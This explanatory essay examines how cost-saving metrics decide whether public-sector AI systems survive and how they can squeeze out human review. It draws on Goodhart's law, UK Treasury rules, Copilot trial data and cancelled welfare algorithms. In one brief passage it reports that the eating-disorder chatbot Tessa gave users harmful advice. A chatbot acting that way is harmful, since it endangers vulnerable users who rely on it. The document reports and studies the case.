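# Cost-saving metrics and the survival of AI deployments: how to judge savings without losing human oversight

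## What savings metrics, human oversight and selection mean here

Public bodies and companies often judge an AI system by the money or staff time it saves them. They may use this figure to decide whether to buy the system, extend it to more work, pay its supplier in full or switch it off. The wages of anyone who checks the system's output reduce the savings, but the figure may well leave out the mistakes those people catch.

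In this invented example, a benefits office handles 50,000 claims a year. Each takes £40 of staff time, for a total of £2 million. Two suppliers offer an AI. System A decides every claim alone and costs £500,000 a year. System B uses similar software at the same price, but passes the most doubtful tenth of claims to staff. These claims take longer, at £60 each, so review adds £300,000 and brings B's cost to £800,000. The office's budget report has one line for the project, which shows the finance director a saving of £1.5 million with A or £1.2 million with B, but not what staff found in the 5,000 doubtful claims.

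### Savings and baselines

A *savings metric* scores a system by how much less money or staff time the organisation spends than it would have without the system. The £1.5 million is one example. Another would be the minutes saved per patient in a hospital that uses AI to draft clinical notes.

The *baseline* is what the cost and output would have been without the system, which can only be estimated because nobody can observe it. The £2 million above is based on staff continuing to spend £40 on each claim. If the office had already planned a simpler form that would cut this to £35, the baseline would fall to £1.75 million and A's saving to £1.25 million, though nothing about A would have changed. In *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending, the UK Treasury calls the benchmark "business as usual" and points out that this does not mean doing nothing, since people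 and public bodies would have acted anyway within their existing budgets. Officials who overestimate the cost of business as usual make the new proposal look better than it is.

A *cashable saving* is one that a manager can take out of a budget. If the benefits office cuts its payroll by £1 million, it can spend that money on something else. If the AI instead frees twenty minutes a day for each caseworker, and the caseworkers spend them on other claims, the office benefits but its budget stays the same. *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025), the Treasury's rules for how departments count savings, makes this distinction using the example of ten staff who answer 100 queries an hour, then 150 after a new IT system arrives. The department can keep its budget and answer more queries, or cut the budget and keep answering 100, but only the cut releases cash. Headline totals can mix the two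 kinds of saving. An official told a committee of the UK Parliament that £3.4 billion of the £4.4 billion in government savings for 2021–22 was cashable.

There is a good case for counting savings. Auditors can check a cash figure against the accounts, which they can't do for most claims about new technology, and money an office saves on processing claims can pay for something people need more. The Treasury's rules are also stricter than the one-line budget report in the example. A department must subtract what it spent to achieve the saving, the saving must recur in later years, and it counts as an efficiency only if outputs or outcomes hold steady or improve. Still, UK departments are under considerable pressure to save. They are to find almost £14 billion of efficiency gains by 2028–29, the Treasury names AI as one way to find them, and from 2026–27 departments must report their progress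 in their annual accounts.

### Human oversight

*Human oversight* means people's practical ability to notice, question, correct and stop what an AI system does. A caseworker with an override button and forty seconds per claim is allowed to correct the system but can hardly do so in practice.

European law comes close to this definition. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Developers, in turn, must build such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they apply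 from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I.

An *oversight-preserving design* is a system built so that people can still detect and reverse its errors at the volume at which it runs. Whether System B qualifies depends on whether staff have time for 5,000 referrals, whether each file shows them why the claim looked doubtful, and whether their correction takes effect before a claimant misses a payment. Someone would also have to sample the other 45,000 claims, since reviewers never see the errors the system makes with high confidence. If claims double while the review team stays the same size, B can stop qualifying without any change to its software. The design therefore includes the staffing and procedures, and a buyer cannot tell from the product description alone whether a system qualifies.

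### How evaluation selects systems

*Selection by evaluation* means that organisations keep and copy the systems that score well and drop the rest, whether or not anyone intends the result.

Selection takes three steps. Systems differ, as A and B do, in ways that affect the score. Organisations keep or drop systems according to that score. Other organisations then adopt the systems that were kept. Imagine forty councils, half with A and half with B. At renewal, the finance directors compare savings, and five of the councils with B switch to A. The next forty buyers ask their neighbours which system did well, and most choose A. After a few rounds, A is nearly everywhere. Each council made a defensible choice by comparing two savings figures, and no one decided that doubtful claims should go without human review.

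The process stops if any step is missing. If a council would renew either system for other reasons, such as a legal duty or a long contract, the difference in savings does not affect renewal. The process also stops if review pays for itself within the office's own budget, because B then has the better score.

Selection works through adoption, meaning which systems organisations buy, renew and extend, and through tuning, meaning changes to a system's objective, thresholds, prompts or training that make it score better on a metric. In a council that keeps B, a manager under pressure to save can raise the level of doubt at which B refers a claim to staff. If referrals fall from 10 percent of claims to 4 percent, the council spends £180,000 less on review, and B has moved more than halfway towards A without a new contract. Adoption usually leaves a procurement file, but a changed threshold may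 leave one line in a settings log, so an auditor who reads only contracts could miss most of what happened.

The comparison with biology is useful up to a point. In 2016, Smaldino and McElreath described the spread of bad science as natural selection driven by incentives. But genes vary blindly, whereas a supplier who knows how buyers will score the product can design for that score from the start, which makes the process faster than biological evolution. Copying is also looser, since a council can copy its neighbour's software without copying its review team. Most importantly, the people who run the selection can see where it is heading and change the metric, which no animal population can do. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) makes a related argument that the drift Smaldino and McElreath described in science is not inevitable, because it depends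 on how hard it is to verify a result, and AI could make verification easier. By the same reasoning, cheaper review would narrow the gap between A and B even if every buyer still chose by savings.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Three statements about metrics come up in almost every discussion of this kind. Writers often treat them as one idea, but their claims differ in ways that matter for savings.

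Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England, as Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* records. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets. Each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, apparently most severely for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The sentence is in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", which the Reserve Bank of Australia printed in its conference volumes in 1976. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation.

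Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions of the period the data come from. For example, while people decided all the claims, a low cost per claim may have been a fair sign of a well-run office, since a badly run one spends money on redoing its own work. Once buyers choose software by cost per claim, suppliers can lower the cost by removing the checks, so a low cost may no longer be a reliable sign.

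Donald Campbell was an American social scientist who studied how to evaluate public programmes. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, Campbell (1979) argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it is exposed to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was supposed to track. He called these two claims laws, but admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one of his examples, managers at an employment office rated staff on the number of cases they handled, and the staff gave quick interviews that did little good. Versions of Campbell's idea date back to 1969, so he probably preceded Goodhart.

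The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the spread of audit in British universities. Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, who had attributed much the same idea to Goodhart a year earlier. Her version covers any measure and drops Goodhart's qualifier "tend to".

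The benefits office's £1.5 million saving from System A can be entirely true, in which case an auditor who looks only for false figures would pass the office. The saving measures the office's spending as well as it ever did, so Strathern's sentence fits the case rather badly. Goodhart's point is that the inference from "costs less" to "is better value" may have failed. The work has also changed, as the second of Campbell's laws describes, because nobody reads the doubtful claims any more.

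In his later account, Goodhart added that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may ignore it when they notice others manipulating the result. A department that announces a saving from AI is in the same position if it also decides how thoroughly to check for the AI's errors.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which relying on a metric can go wrong. Formal work such as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that pushing harder on an imperfect measure can stay useful, become useless or turn harmful, depending on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. None of this establishes a law in the physicist's sense or gives the size of the effect.

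### Why oversight is exposed

Judging a deployment by its savings could in principle lead managers to cut any feature that costs money. Human oversight is more at risk than most because its costs are easier to see than its benefits. Reviewers' wages appear in the budget every month, under a heading that a manager can cut. The budget doesn't show the wrong refusals that reviewers prevent or the appeals that would have followed.

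Suppose the staff who review System B's doubtful claims stop 1,000 wrong refusals a year, each of which would have caused £400 of harm in appeals, delay and hardship. Review then prevents £400,000 of harm for £300,000. B's *full cost* (running cost plus the cost of errors, appeals and delays, whoever bears it) is therefore £100,000 lower than A's. If each error caused only £200 of harm, A would have the lower full cost, so review is not worth its price everywhere. But the budget line is the same in both cases. Much of the £400 would have fallen on a tribunal or on the claimant, some of it in a later year.

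Part of this asymmetry is built into government accounting. In *Government efficiencies and savings (2022/23)* (2025), the UK government notes that some improvements, such as higher quality or avoided expenditure, do not deliver cashable savings. Cutting a reviewer's post therefore produces a cashable saving immediately, while the errors that reviewer would have prevented count at best as avoided expenditure.

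As a safeguard, the Treasury requires that a saving not harm performance or outcomes. It also rules out savings that cause unplanned costs elsewhere in the department, in other departments or in local government. This second rule doesn't cover costs to claimants, so their protection depends on the rule about outcomes, and applying that rule takes evidence. Under System B, review staff supply some of that evidence because they record each wrong refusal they find. Under System A, a wrong refusal comes to light mainly when the claimant appeals, and many people who could appeal may not. An office that moves from System B to System A could therefore record fewer errors while making more, and report in good faith that outcomes had not worsened.

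## Find the decisions in which a savings figure keeps or ends an AI system

Reviewers can find out whether savings determine if an AI system is kept by examining the meetings at which somebody could have ended it. Five are worth checking: approval of the business case, the setting of a later budget, the end of the pilot, payment of the supplier and renewal of the contract. Different people make each decision and look at different figures.

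### The business case

At this stage the saving is only a forecast. A senior official sponsors the project, a finance team checks the numbers, and a finance ministry may make the final decision on large projects. According to Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector*, the UK Treasury wants investment cases to show a cashable return within the three years of the spending review.

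That rule shuts out programmes such as Sure Start, for young children and their families, which pays back over a whole childhood and beyond. AI that speeds up a service with a backlog is also less likely to qualify, because managers will probably keep the staff and clear the backlog. The rule favours AI for administrative work where demand is steady and staff can already meet it, such as answering calls, entering data from paper forms and checking applications by hand. It therefore steers money towards software that replaces people who check things, even if nobody at the Treasury intends that.

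A payback deadline can also eliminate a design with human review. Suppose either system in the benefits office example would cost £4 million to install and had to save that much within three years. System A, which decides every claim alone, saves £1.5 million a year, or £4.5 million in three years, and passes. System B, which refers doubtful claims to staff, saves £3.6 million in three years and fails. Counting the £400,000 of harm that B's reviewers prevent each year would put B ahead, at £4.8 million, but most of that prevented harm isn't cash the office could take out of its budget.

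### The saving already taken out of the budget

A finance director can cut a service's budget for next year by the forecast saving before any results are in. If the benefits office books System A's £1.5 million saving this way, its claims budget falls from £2 million to £500,000. System A fits that budget exactly, but System B, at £800,000, exceeds it by 60 percent. Before the cut, the £300,000 of review that now puts System B over budget only made a large saving somewhat smaller.

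This is probably the strongest pressure of the five. In the other four decisions, someone can still choose the more expensive option if its review seems worth the money. Here the budget is cut before anyone has seen an error rate, and cancelling the system doesn't restore it. Suppose correcting A's mistakes costs £1.5 million a year in staff time, which wipes out the saving. The office is then £1.5 million over budget whether it keeps A or goes back to caseworkers, and the quickest way to shrink that gap is to correct fewer mistakes. A booked saving may therefore have more effect on how much review a system gets than on whether the system survives.

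This ranking is an inference from how budgets work, and a finance director who notices the problem can resist the pressure by restoring the money. UK departments with efficiency targets have less room to do so. The consultants Bolton and Ainsley (2026) warn in *Government may need to rethink its search area* that automating contact with the public brings less improvement than departments expect.

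An organization can also keep counting on a promised saving after the evidence no longer supports it. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) describes Phoenix, a payroll system for Canadian civil servants. The government began the project in 2009 and expected it to save C$70 million a year. In 2018 a Senate committee reported that the savings had not appeared and that the system had cost C$2.2 billion. About 150,000 employees had received wrong or late pay. Phoenix is ordinary payroll software, and promised savings are not always recorded as actual savings. But the committee also complained that the project went ahead with minimal independent oversight, and that complaint would apply equally well to AI.

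### The end of the pilot

When a pilot ends, a politician or senior manager sees the first real results alongside the forecast saving from full use. Human review may be easier to justify during the pilot, when managers can treat it as a temporary cost of testing. The argument over who will pay for it starts when the system expands to every case.

Amsterdam reached this point with Smart Check, a model intended to take over from caseworkers the choice of which welfare applications fraud investigators should examine. The city began designing it in 2019. Officials projected a saving of €2.4 million a year and hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it scored applicants on 15 characteristics, including their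 assets and any earlier benefits. In its first test, in May 2022, it wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. The developers reweighted the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In internal tests, the reweighted model also appeared 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

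The city tested Smart Check on real applications from April to July 2023. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department made the decision. A person also reviewed each application that the model scored, so the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. Over nearly 1,600 applications, the model flagged more people for investigation, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. It was again biased, but in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals. The project manager wanted perhaps another twelve months to refine the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs,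 stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify.

Amsterdam ended the project after spending an estimated €535,000, less than a quarter of the projected saving for a single year. The council never learned the exact cost, so its members could hardly have weighed it. The pilot had given the city reason to doubt the saving as well as the system's fairness, since a model that flags more people without being more accurate makes more work for investigators. A system that was biased but did save money would better test whether fairness outweighs savings. Dutch politics also mattered, since the national government had resigned in 2021 after officials using a risk-profiling algorithm wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The comparison with caseworkers is the most useful part of the case for other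 places. Without people judging the same applications, the city would have had only a count of flags and a forecast saving of €2.4 million.

Other pilots have ended for reasons that mix money with performance. The London borough of Hackney dropped a system for identifying children at risk after spending £361,400 on it over four years, according to Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019). In IT Pro's *Automated software proves faulty for councils*, a council spokesperson said that the pilot had not realised its expected benefits and that the data was more limited than the council had envisaged. "Expected benefits" could mean cash, safer children or both. Booth (2025), in *Welfare system AI pilots dropped over 'false starts'*, reported that UK ministers had shut down or dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes for the welfare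 system. Officials had admitted that it was hard to make such systems scalable, reliable and thoroughly tested.

### Payment and renewal

Once a system is running, a contract manager checks the supplier's invoice against the measure set in the contract, which might be cases closed, days per decision or money saved. A supplier that employs the reviewers pays for every extra check and gains nothing from it unless the contract also measures errors. Medicare's WISeR pilot, which survived a Senate vote, ties suppliers' pay to savings.

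In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM and a call-centre company to automate applications for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. According to Redden and colleagues, IBM's system and the call-centre workers denied help to thousands of people to meet the contract's demands for faster decisions. Those demands shaped the service for almost three years, until public complaints about long waits, lost documents and improper rejections led the governor to cancel the contract in 2009. The state spent years in court with IBM.

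At renewal, the head of the service and the procurement team compare the price of another term with the saving so far. A competitor, if there is one, can undercut that price by leaving out the reviewers. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity-sector professionals about AI in local government. Some described a market with few specialist suppliers, in which councils are largely at the vendors' mercy. A council that can't switch may renew a system that saves very little. Its manager can still increase the saving by cutting the review team, so a poor saving may lead to reviewers losing their jobs while the software stays in place.

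### Why public bodies have cancelled systems

If savings alone decided which AI systems survive, most cancelled systems would be ones that failed to save money. Redden and colleagues collected 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused, cancelled or banned: 33 in North America, 21 in Europe (10 of them in the UK) and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. More than half concerned policing and law. They asked experts for examples, searched news reports and official documents, and recorded every factor that had influenced each decision, so one system can count under several factors.

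| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Officials' doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

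The table has no separate row for cost. This is evidence against the idea that savings decide whether a system survives, but weaker evidence than it seems. "Effectiveness" here means whether a system did what officials designed it to do, so a fraud detector that recovers no money also counts as ineffective. Eighteen of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums that officials imposed before use, many of them on facial recognition, where savings were hardly at issue. The search also favoured public disputes, and a council that let a contract lapse because the software saved nothing would have given journalists little to write about.

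The 31 systems that public bodies cancelled after putting them into use are more informative. Critical media coverage played a part in 17 of these cases, and a government review or legal challenge in 18. Outside pressure was sometimes slow to work. Australia's Robodebt, which sent thousands of people incorrect demands to repay benefits, ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. It may have lasted because of the money it was meant to recover, because ministers were reluctant to admit a mistake, or both.

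*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) usefully includes systems that survived. It covers 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, of which 24 had led to abandonment and 16 had not. Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems. They responded faster when criticism was highly visible, while cases that went through courts or regulators took much longer, often years. The study can't show how often savings decide a system's fate, because it counts a system as abandoned only if it was stopped because of harm. Few owners explained their decisions publicly, and the researchers suspect that some had unstated reasons, such as financial projections.

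One of their cases bears on booked savings. The US National Eating Disorders Association dropped its chatbot, Tessa, after users reported harmful advice, even though it had recently fired its helpline staff. So an organisation can abandon a system even after the people who did similar work have gone. A charity may be freer to do this than a benefits office, which has to keep processing claims.

Cost is among the reasons researchers find for ending AI projects when they look beyond public scandals. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed about 160 academic and other sources on why organisations abandon AI or never build it, examined recorded incidents, and surveyed practitioners. Their list of reasons includes systems too expensive to build or maintain, changed priorities, and weak support from leaders. They found that many of the reasons in real cases had little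 to do with ethics. Some of these projects end before launch, so campaigners would never hear of them.

### What company figures can and can't settle

Official surveys of private companies mostly measure AI use, so they give only indirect evidence about abandonment. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2 percent of businesses reported using AI to produce goods or deliver services, up from 12.2 percent a year earlier and 6.1 percent in 2024. Cost limited AI use at 10.6 percent of businesses, while 13.4 percent said cybersecurity or privacy did.

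AI use grew even though few firms had cut staff. In the 2025 survey, nearly 90 percent of the Canadian businesses using AI reported no change in employment, according to BetaKit's *StatsCan finds AI adoption has doubled in businesses*. Those firms may still have gained financially by avoiding new hiring or selling more, but most of them can't have kept using AI because it reduced their payroll.

The US figures are harder to interpret. Gizmodo reported a slight decline in AI use at large American firms in mid-2025, based on a Census Bureau survey. The survey asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", and IT Pro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* points out that a firm using it for customer service or administration might answer no. From December 2025 to May 2026, the share of all firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent, according to Digital Watch's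 *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. A flat share could mean that hardly any firms stopped using AI, or that as many stopped as started. These figures don't show how many AI projects companies abandon, let alone how many they abandon for lack of savings.

### Adopting AI to keep up

A rival explanation is that savings figures are mostly for show. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field become alike for reasons that often have little to do with efficiency. Organisations give way to the governments and funders they depend on. When they are unsure what works, they copy peers that seem successful. They also hire people whose professional training taught them the same ideas. All this makes them look legitimate, whether or not they perform better.

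In its 2025 AI plan, the UK government urges the public sector to "rapidly pilot and scale" AI. Lyu and colleagues cite a Local Government Association report that 95 percent of councils already use or are exploring generative AI. They conclude from their interviews that councils buy AI because they are anxious to keep pace, without clear evidence that it pays. Staff tend to count the gains in hours, not cash, and councils rarely mention error rates, rework, complaints or appeals when they discuss the results. American agencies may be similar, since Chappidi and Singh cite interview research in which pressure from outside organisations strongly influenced whether agencies adopted AI tools.

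On this account, a council that adopts AI to look modern also has good reason to drop the system once it makes the council look careless, which would explain why so many cancellations follow press coverage, protests and lawsuits. The account also explains the savings figure, since on this view officials choose the system first and find the saving afterwards. One interviewee wanted proof of a return because a public authority "can't be seen to be spending public money for the sake of it".

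The evidence is limited, however. Lyu and colleagues recruited their 17 interviewees largely through existing contacts and referrals, and anxiety better explains why councils start using AI than why they keep it. Legitimacy and savings are also hard to separate when a funder requires a savings figure. A department that wants AI for its image must still show the Treasury a cashable return, and the design it proposes has to produce one.

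The two explanations differ most on what happens to reviewers. Managers who need the cash cut review because it costs money. If they want legitimacy instead, they have a reason to keep it, since a human in the loop reassures the public, but little reason to find out whether reviewers have time to catch anything. An auditor who finds an impressive oversight policy but reviewers who get only forty seconds per claim should suspect that managers were seeking legitimacy. If managers eliminated the reviewers' jobs in the year the saving was due, cash is the more likely cause.

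### Would a zero saving end it?

Savings seem to matter most when officials approve a system and set its budget, while the best-documented cancellations had more to do with poor performance and public controversy. Much less is known about the many systems that nobody campaigns against. For any of these, a reader can ask the person who will sign the renewal whether they would drop the system if it turned out to save nothing and everything else stayed the same.

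It's best to get the answer in writing before the results arrive, because afterwards most officials can think of some other benefit. Documents should support the answer. For a yes, these could be an exit clause tied to savings or a record of ending earlier systems that saved nothing. Someone who answers no should be able to name another benefit and give a figure for it, such as shorter waits or fewer wrongful investigations. Amsterdam might have managed this, because it judged the Smart Check pilot on bias and accuracy, and a fair and accurate system could have spared people needless investigations even if it saved nothing. If the official can't name another benefit, the system probably survives for appearances or politics.

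If the finance director has already taken the expected saving out of the office's budget, the office may keep a useless system because dropping it would not bring the money back. So a manager's assurance that the office wouldn't switch the system off if the savings fell short proves little. A better question is what the manager would cut to cover the shortfall. If the manager would cut the people who check the system's decisions, the savings figure is determining what kind of system survives, even if nobody would ever switch it off.

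## Check whether the claimed saving is real

When officials say that an AI system saves £1 million a year, the figure may come from a smaller payroll or from a survey in which staff guessed how many minutes the system saved them. Only the smaller payroll is a cashable saving. An auditor can test either claim in five steps.

1. Fix the baseline before the system goes live. Record what the work costs, how much of it staff complete and how often they get it wrong. List the changes that would have happened anyway, such as a simpler form.
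2. Find a comparison group, meaning staff who do the same work over the same months without the system. Drawing lots for the first licences works best, because volunteers are usually keener than their colleagues. If every office will get the system eventually, the last ones in line can serve as the comparison.
3. Subtract what the system costs to run, including the time staff spend checking its output, and what it cost to introduce.
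4. Separate cash from freed minutes. If the saving is cashable, somebody can point to the budget line that fell.
5. Subtract the costs that moved to claimants, appeal bodies or other budgets.

### From a gross figure to a net one

In this invented example, a benefits office gives 100 caseworkers an AI that summarises claim files, and they each report saving 30 minutes a day. Over 220 working days that makes 11,000 hours, and at £25 an hour the supplier can advertise a saving of £275,000 a year. But caseworkers in a neighbouring office without the AI also saved 6 minutes a day each, because both offices had introduced a simpler form. Licences and support cost £40,000 a year. Set-up and training cost £90,000, which the office spreads over three years. Faulty summaries lead to 200 extra appeals a year, each costing the tribunal £250 and the claimant £150.

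| Step | Change | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gross claim | | £275,000 |
| Gain that the comparison group made without the AI | −£55,000 | £220,000 |
| Licences and support | −£40,000 | £180,000 |
| Set-up and training, one year's share | −£30,000 | £150,000 |
| Extra appeals | −£80,000 | £70,000 |

About a quarter of the advertised saving is left, and most of that isn't cash. The freed time adds up to more than five full-time jobs, but it is spread across 100 people who each save 24 minutes a day. The office leaves two posts empty, which frees £80,000 a year. After paying £70,000 for licences, support and a year's share of the set-up cost, it is £10,000 better off. In the first year, when the whole £90,000 set-up cost is due, it is £50,000 worse off.

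It also helps to work out the break-even point. Each minute saved per day is worth about £9,200 a year to this office, and the costs come to £150,000, so the AI has to save a little over 16 minutes a day more than the comparison group gained. A disagreement about the true figure affects the decision only if the estimates fall on opposite sides of that point, as 10 and 19 minutes do but 24 and 28 don't.

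The appeals row is the hardest to fill in and the easiest to leave out. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, published a briefing on claims about AI and public sector productivity. Parker, an associate director at the institute, writes in *Measuring up* (2026), an article on the briefing, that productivity figures rarely account for costs and trade-offs and seldom include a technology's lifetime cost. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* reports that the institute also found many studies leave out the transition period and the other things the money could have bought.

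### What the Copilot trials measured

British departments have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that drafts emails and documents and summarises meetings, often enough to show how much a trial's design affects the result. The UK's Government Digital Service gave it to 20,000 officials in 12 organisations from October to December 2024 (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025). Near the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey about how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. The answers ranged from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the midpoint of each band, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and calculated an average of 26 minutes.

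There was no comparison group, and respondents had no way to say that Copilot had made their work take longer. Parker lists that missing option among the recurring faults of such research, along with relying on people's estimates of how they use their time, which are known to be very poor. However, the 60-minute cap may have understated the saving for some users.

The UK government's announcement, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, stretched the result further by claiming the equivalent of 1,130 people getting a full year back. That figure applies the 26 minutes to all 20,000 licence holders, although almost two-thirds of them hadn't answered the survey and about a fifth weren't using Copilot in a given month. If everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average would be about 9 minutes. This is almost certainly too low, but it shows how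 much of the total depends on people who didn't answer.

A second trial did have a comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without it, who were sampled to match the users' grades and business areas. It asked both groups how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, and estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day.

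The 19-minute estimate depends heavily on the adjustment for interest in AI. The unadjusted difference between the groups was 10 minutes, and it stayed between 10 and 12 when the researchers allowed for grade, age, job and health. It rose to 19 only when they allowed for interest in AI. They argue that enthusiasts would spend longer on these tasks without Copilot, so the unadjusted comparison hides some of the benefit. This may be right, but the survey asked users about their earlier interest after they had used the tool for months, and the researchers concede that the experience could have affected the answers. In the invented benefits office, a saving of 19 minutes would exceed the break-even point, while 10 minutes would lose money.

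It is also unclear what the 19 minutes measure. The department presents them as a daily saving across the eight tasks, but the number is the average of eight separate estimates, from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information. Added together, those estimates come to more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe. So it would be a mistake to compare the 19 minutes with the earlier figure of 26 and conclude that a better method had lowered the estimated saving by 7 minutes.

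Random allocation avoids most of the trouble with enthusiasts. HMRC, the UK tax authority, allocated 3,000 Copilot licences at random, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. Staff again estimated their own savings, but HMRC adjusted for uneven use and survey bias and arrived at about 60 minutes a week, or around 12 minutes a day. This is less than half the cross-government figure.

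The higher numbers have not prevented adoption. Nine of the 12 departments in the first trial kept their licences, according to Microsoft's *AI Data Drop*. NHS England announced Copilot for 505,000 staff after a trial with 30,000 people reported a saving of 43 minutes a day (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*). Savings may not have been the only reason. In the cross-government trial, 82 percent of users said they wouldn't want to go back to working without Copilot, and a department might reasonably pay for a tool its staff want to keep.

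### Whether faster tasks make a service cheaper

A task can take less time without the organisation producing more or spending less. The Department for Business and Trade looked for this in its pilot of 1,000 M365 Copilot licences, about 70 percent of which went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), participants kept a diary for a week. Each time they used Copilot, they recorded how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If they threw the output away, or did the task only because they had Copilot, analysts counted the time as a loss.

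This method is better than asking for a daily average because it lets people report that a task took longer, and some did. Written tasks took less time, while scheduling meetings and generating images took more. The evaluators found no evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement in those who had it. The evidence is thin, since only 300 diaries were usable and the comparison interviews involved six people, who could easily have missed a gain of a few minutes a day.

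An easier check uses the department's usage logs. Licence holders averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, so a saving of 26 minutes a day would require each action to save about 23 minutes. An action could save that much on a long report, but hardly on an email. An auditor who has only a survey can ask the supplier for the logs and do the same calculation.

Faulty output is a more serious problem when the work decides somebody's future. The Home Office piloted an AI that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. Its 2025 evaluation reported a saving of 23 minutes per case, but 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the Home Office removed those from the pilot. In a live service, caseworkers don't know in advance which summaries are faulty. If they read the whole transcript to find out, they lose much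 of the 23 minutes. If they don't, roughly one case in eleven starts from a defective summary, which may lead to more appeals or to people being wrongly refused asylum. The net saving is therefore unknown until somebody measures how long the checking takes.

Whether a saving is real also depends on what staff do with the time they gain. In the work and pensions survey, 89 percent of users spent it on other tasks, which may well be valuable but isn't a cashable saving. Parker describes research on AI transcription for social workers, who hoped to spend more time with the people they help, but some managers implied that they might raise caseloads instead. The researchers also found that social workers varied widely in how long they spent checking the transcripts. If managers raise caseloads based on the average saving, the social workers who check most carefully will lose the most time.

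### How the £45 billion estimate was built

The largest savings figure in the British debate did not come from a trial. Ministers have often cited £45 billion a year as the prize for modernising public services with technology. The press release on the Copilot trial divides it into £36 billion from simplifying and automating services, £4 billion from moving them to cheaper online channels and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error. (The parts add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.)

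The £36 billion appears to be based on an estimate of what software could do. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Harder, better, faster, stronger* reports that in 2023 the government's Central Digital and Data Office judged that almost a third of civil service tasks could be automated. *Public Sector* (Lloyd, 2026), a written government answer to Parliament, cites the same office's finding that AI could reduce baseline spending by 31 percent. The two figures are close enough to suggest that analysts treated the share of tasks that could be automated as the share of spending that could be saved. If the £36 billion was calculated from the 31 percent, the baseline spending would be about £116 billion.

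A claimed saving is weakest where it converts tasks into money. If software can do a third of a caseworker's tasks, the office still pays the full salary until a manager redistributes the other two-thirds and cuts a post, and it also pays for the software. Estimates of how much of a job software can do are uncertain too. Digital Watch reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's concern that researchers increasingly ask language models which tasks language models can perform.

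Lloyd calls the total "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving". This is a fair description, and such an estimate can help a government decide where to run trials. The wording of the press release was less careful, describing a push "to save £45 billion".

### What departments reported in 2025–26

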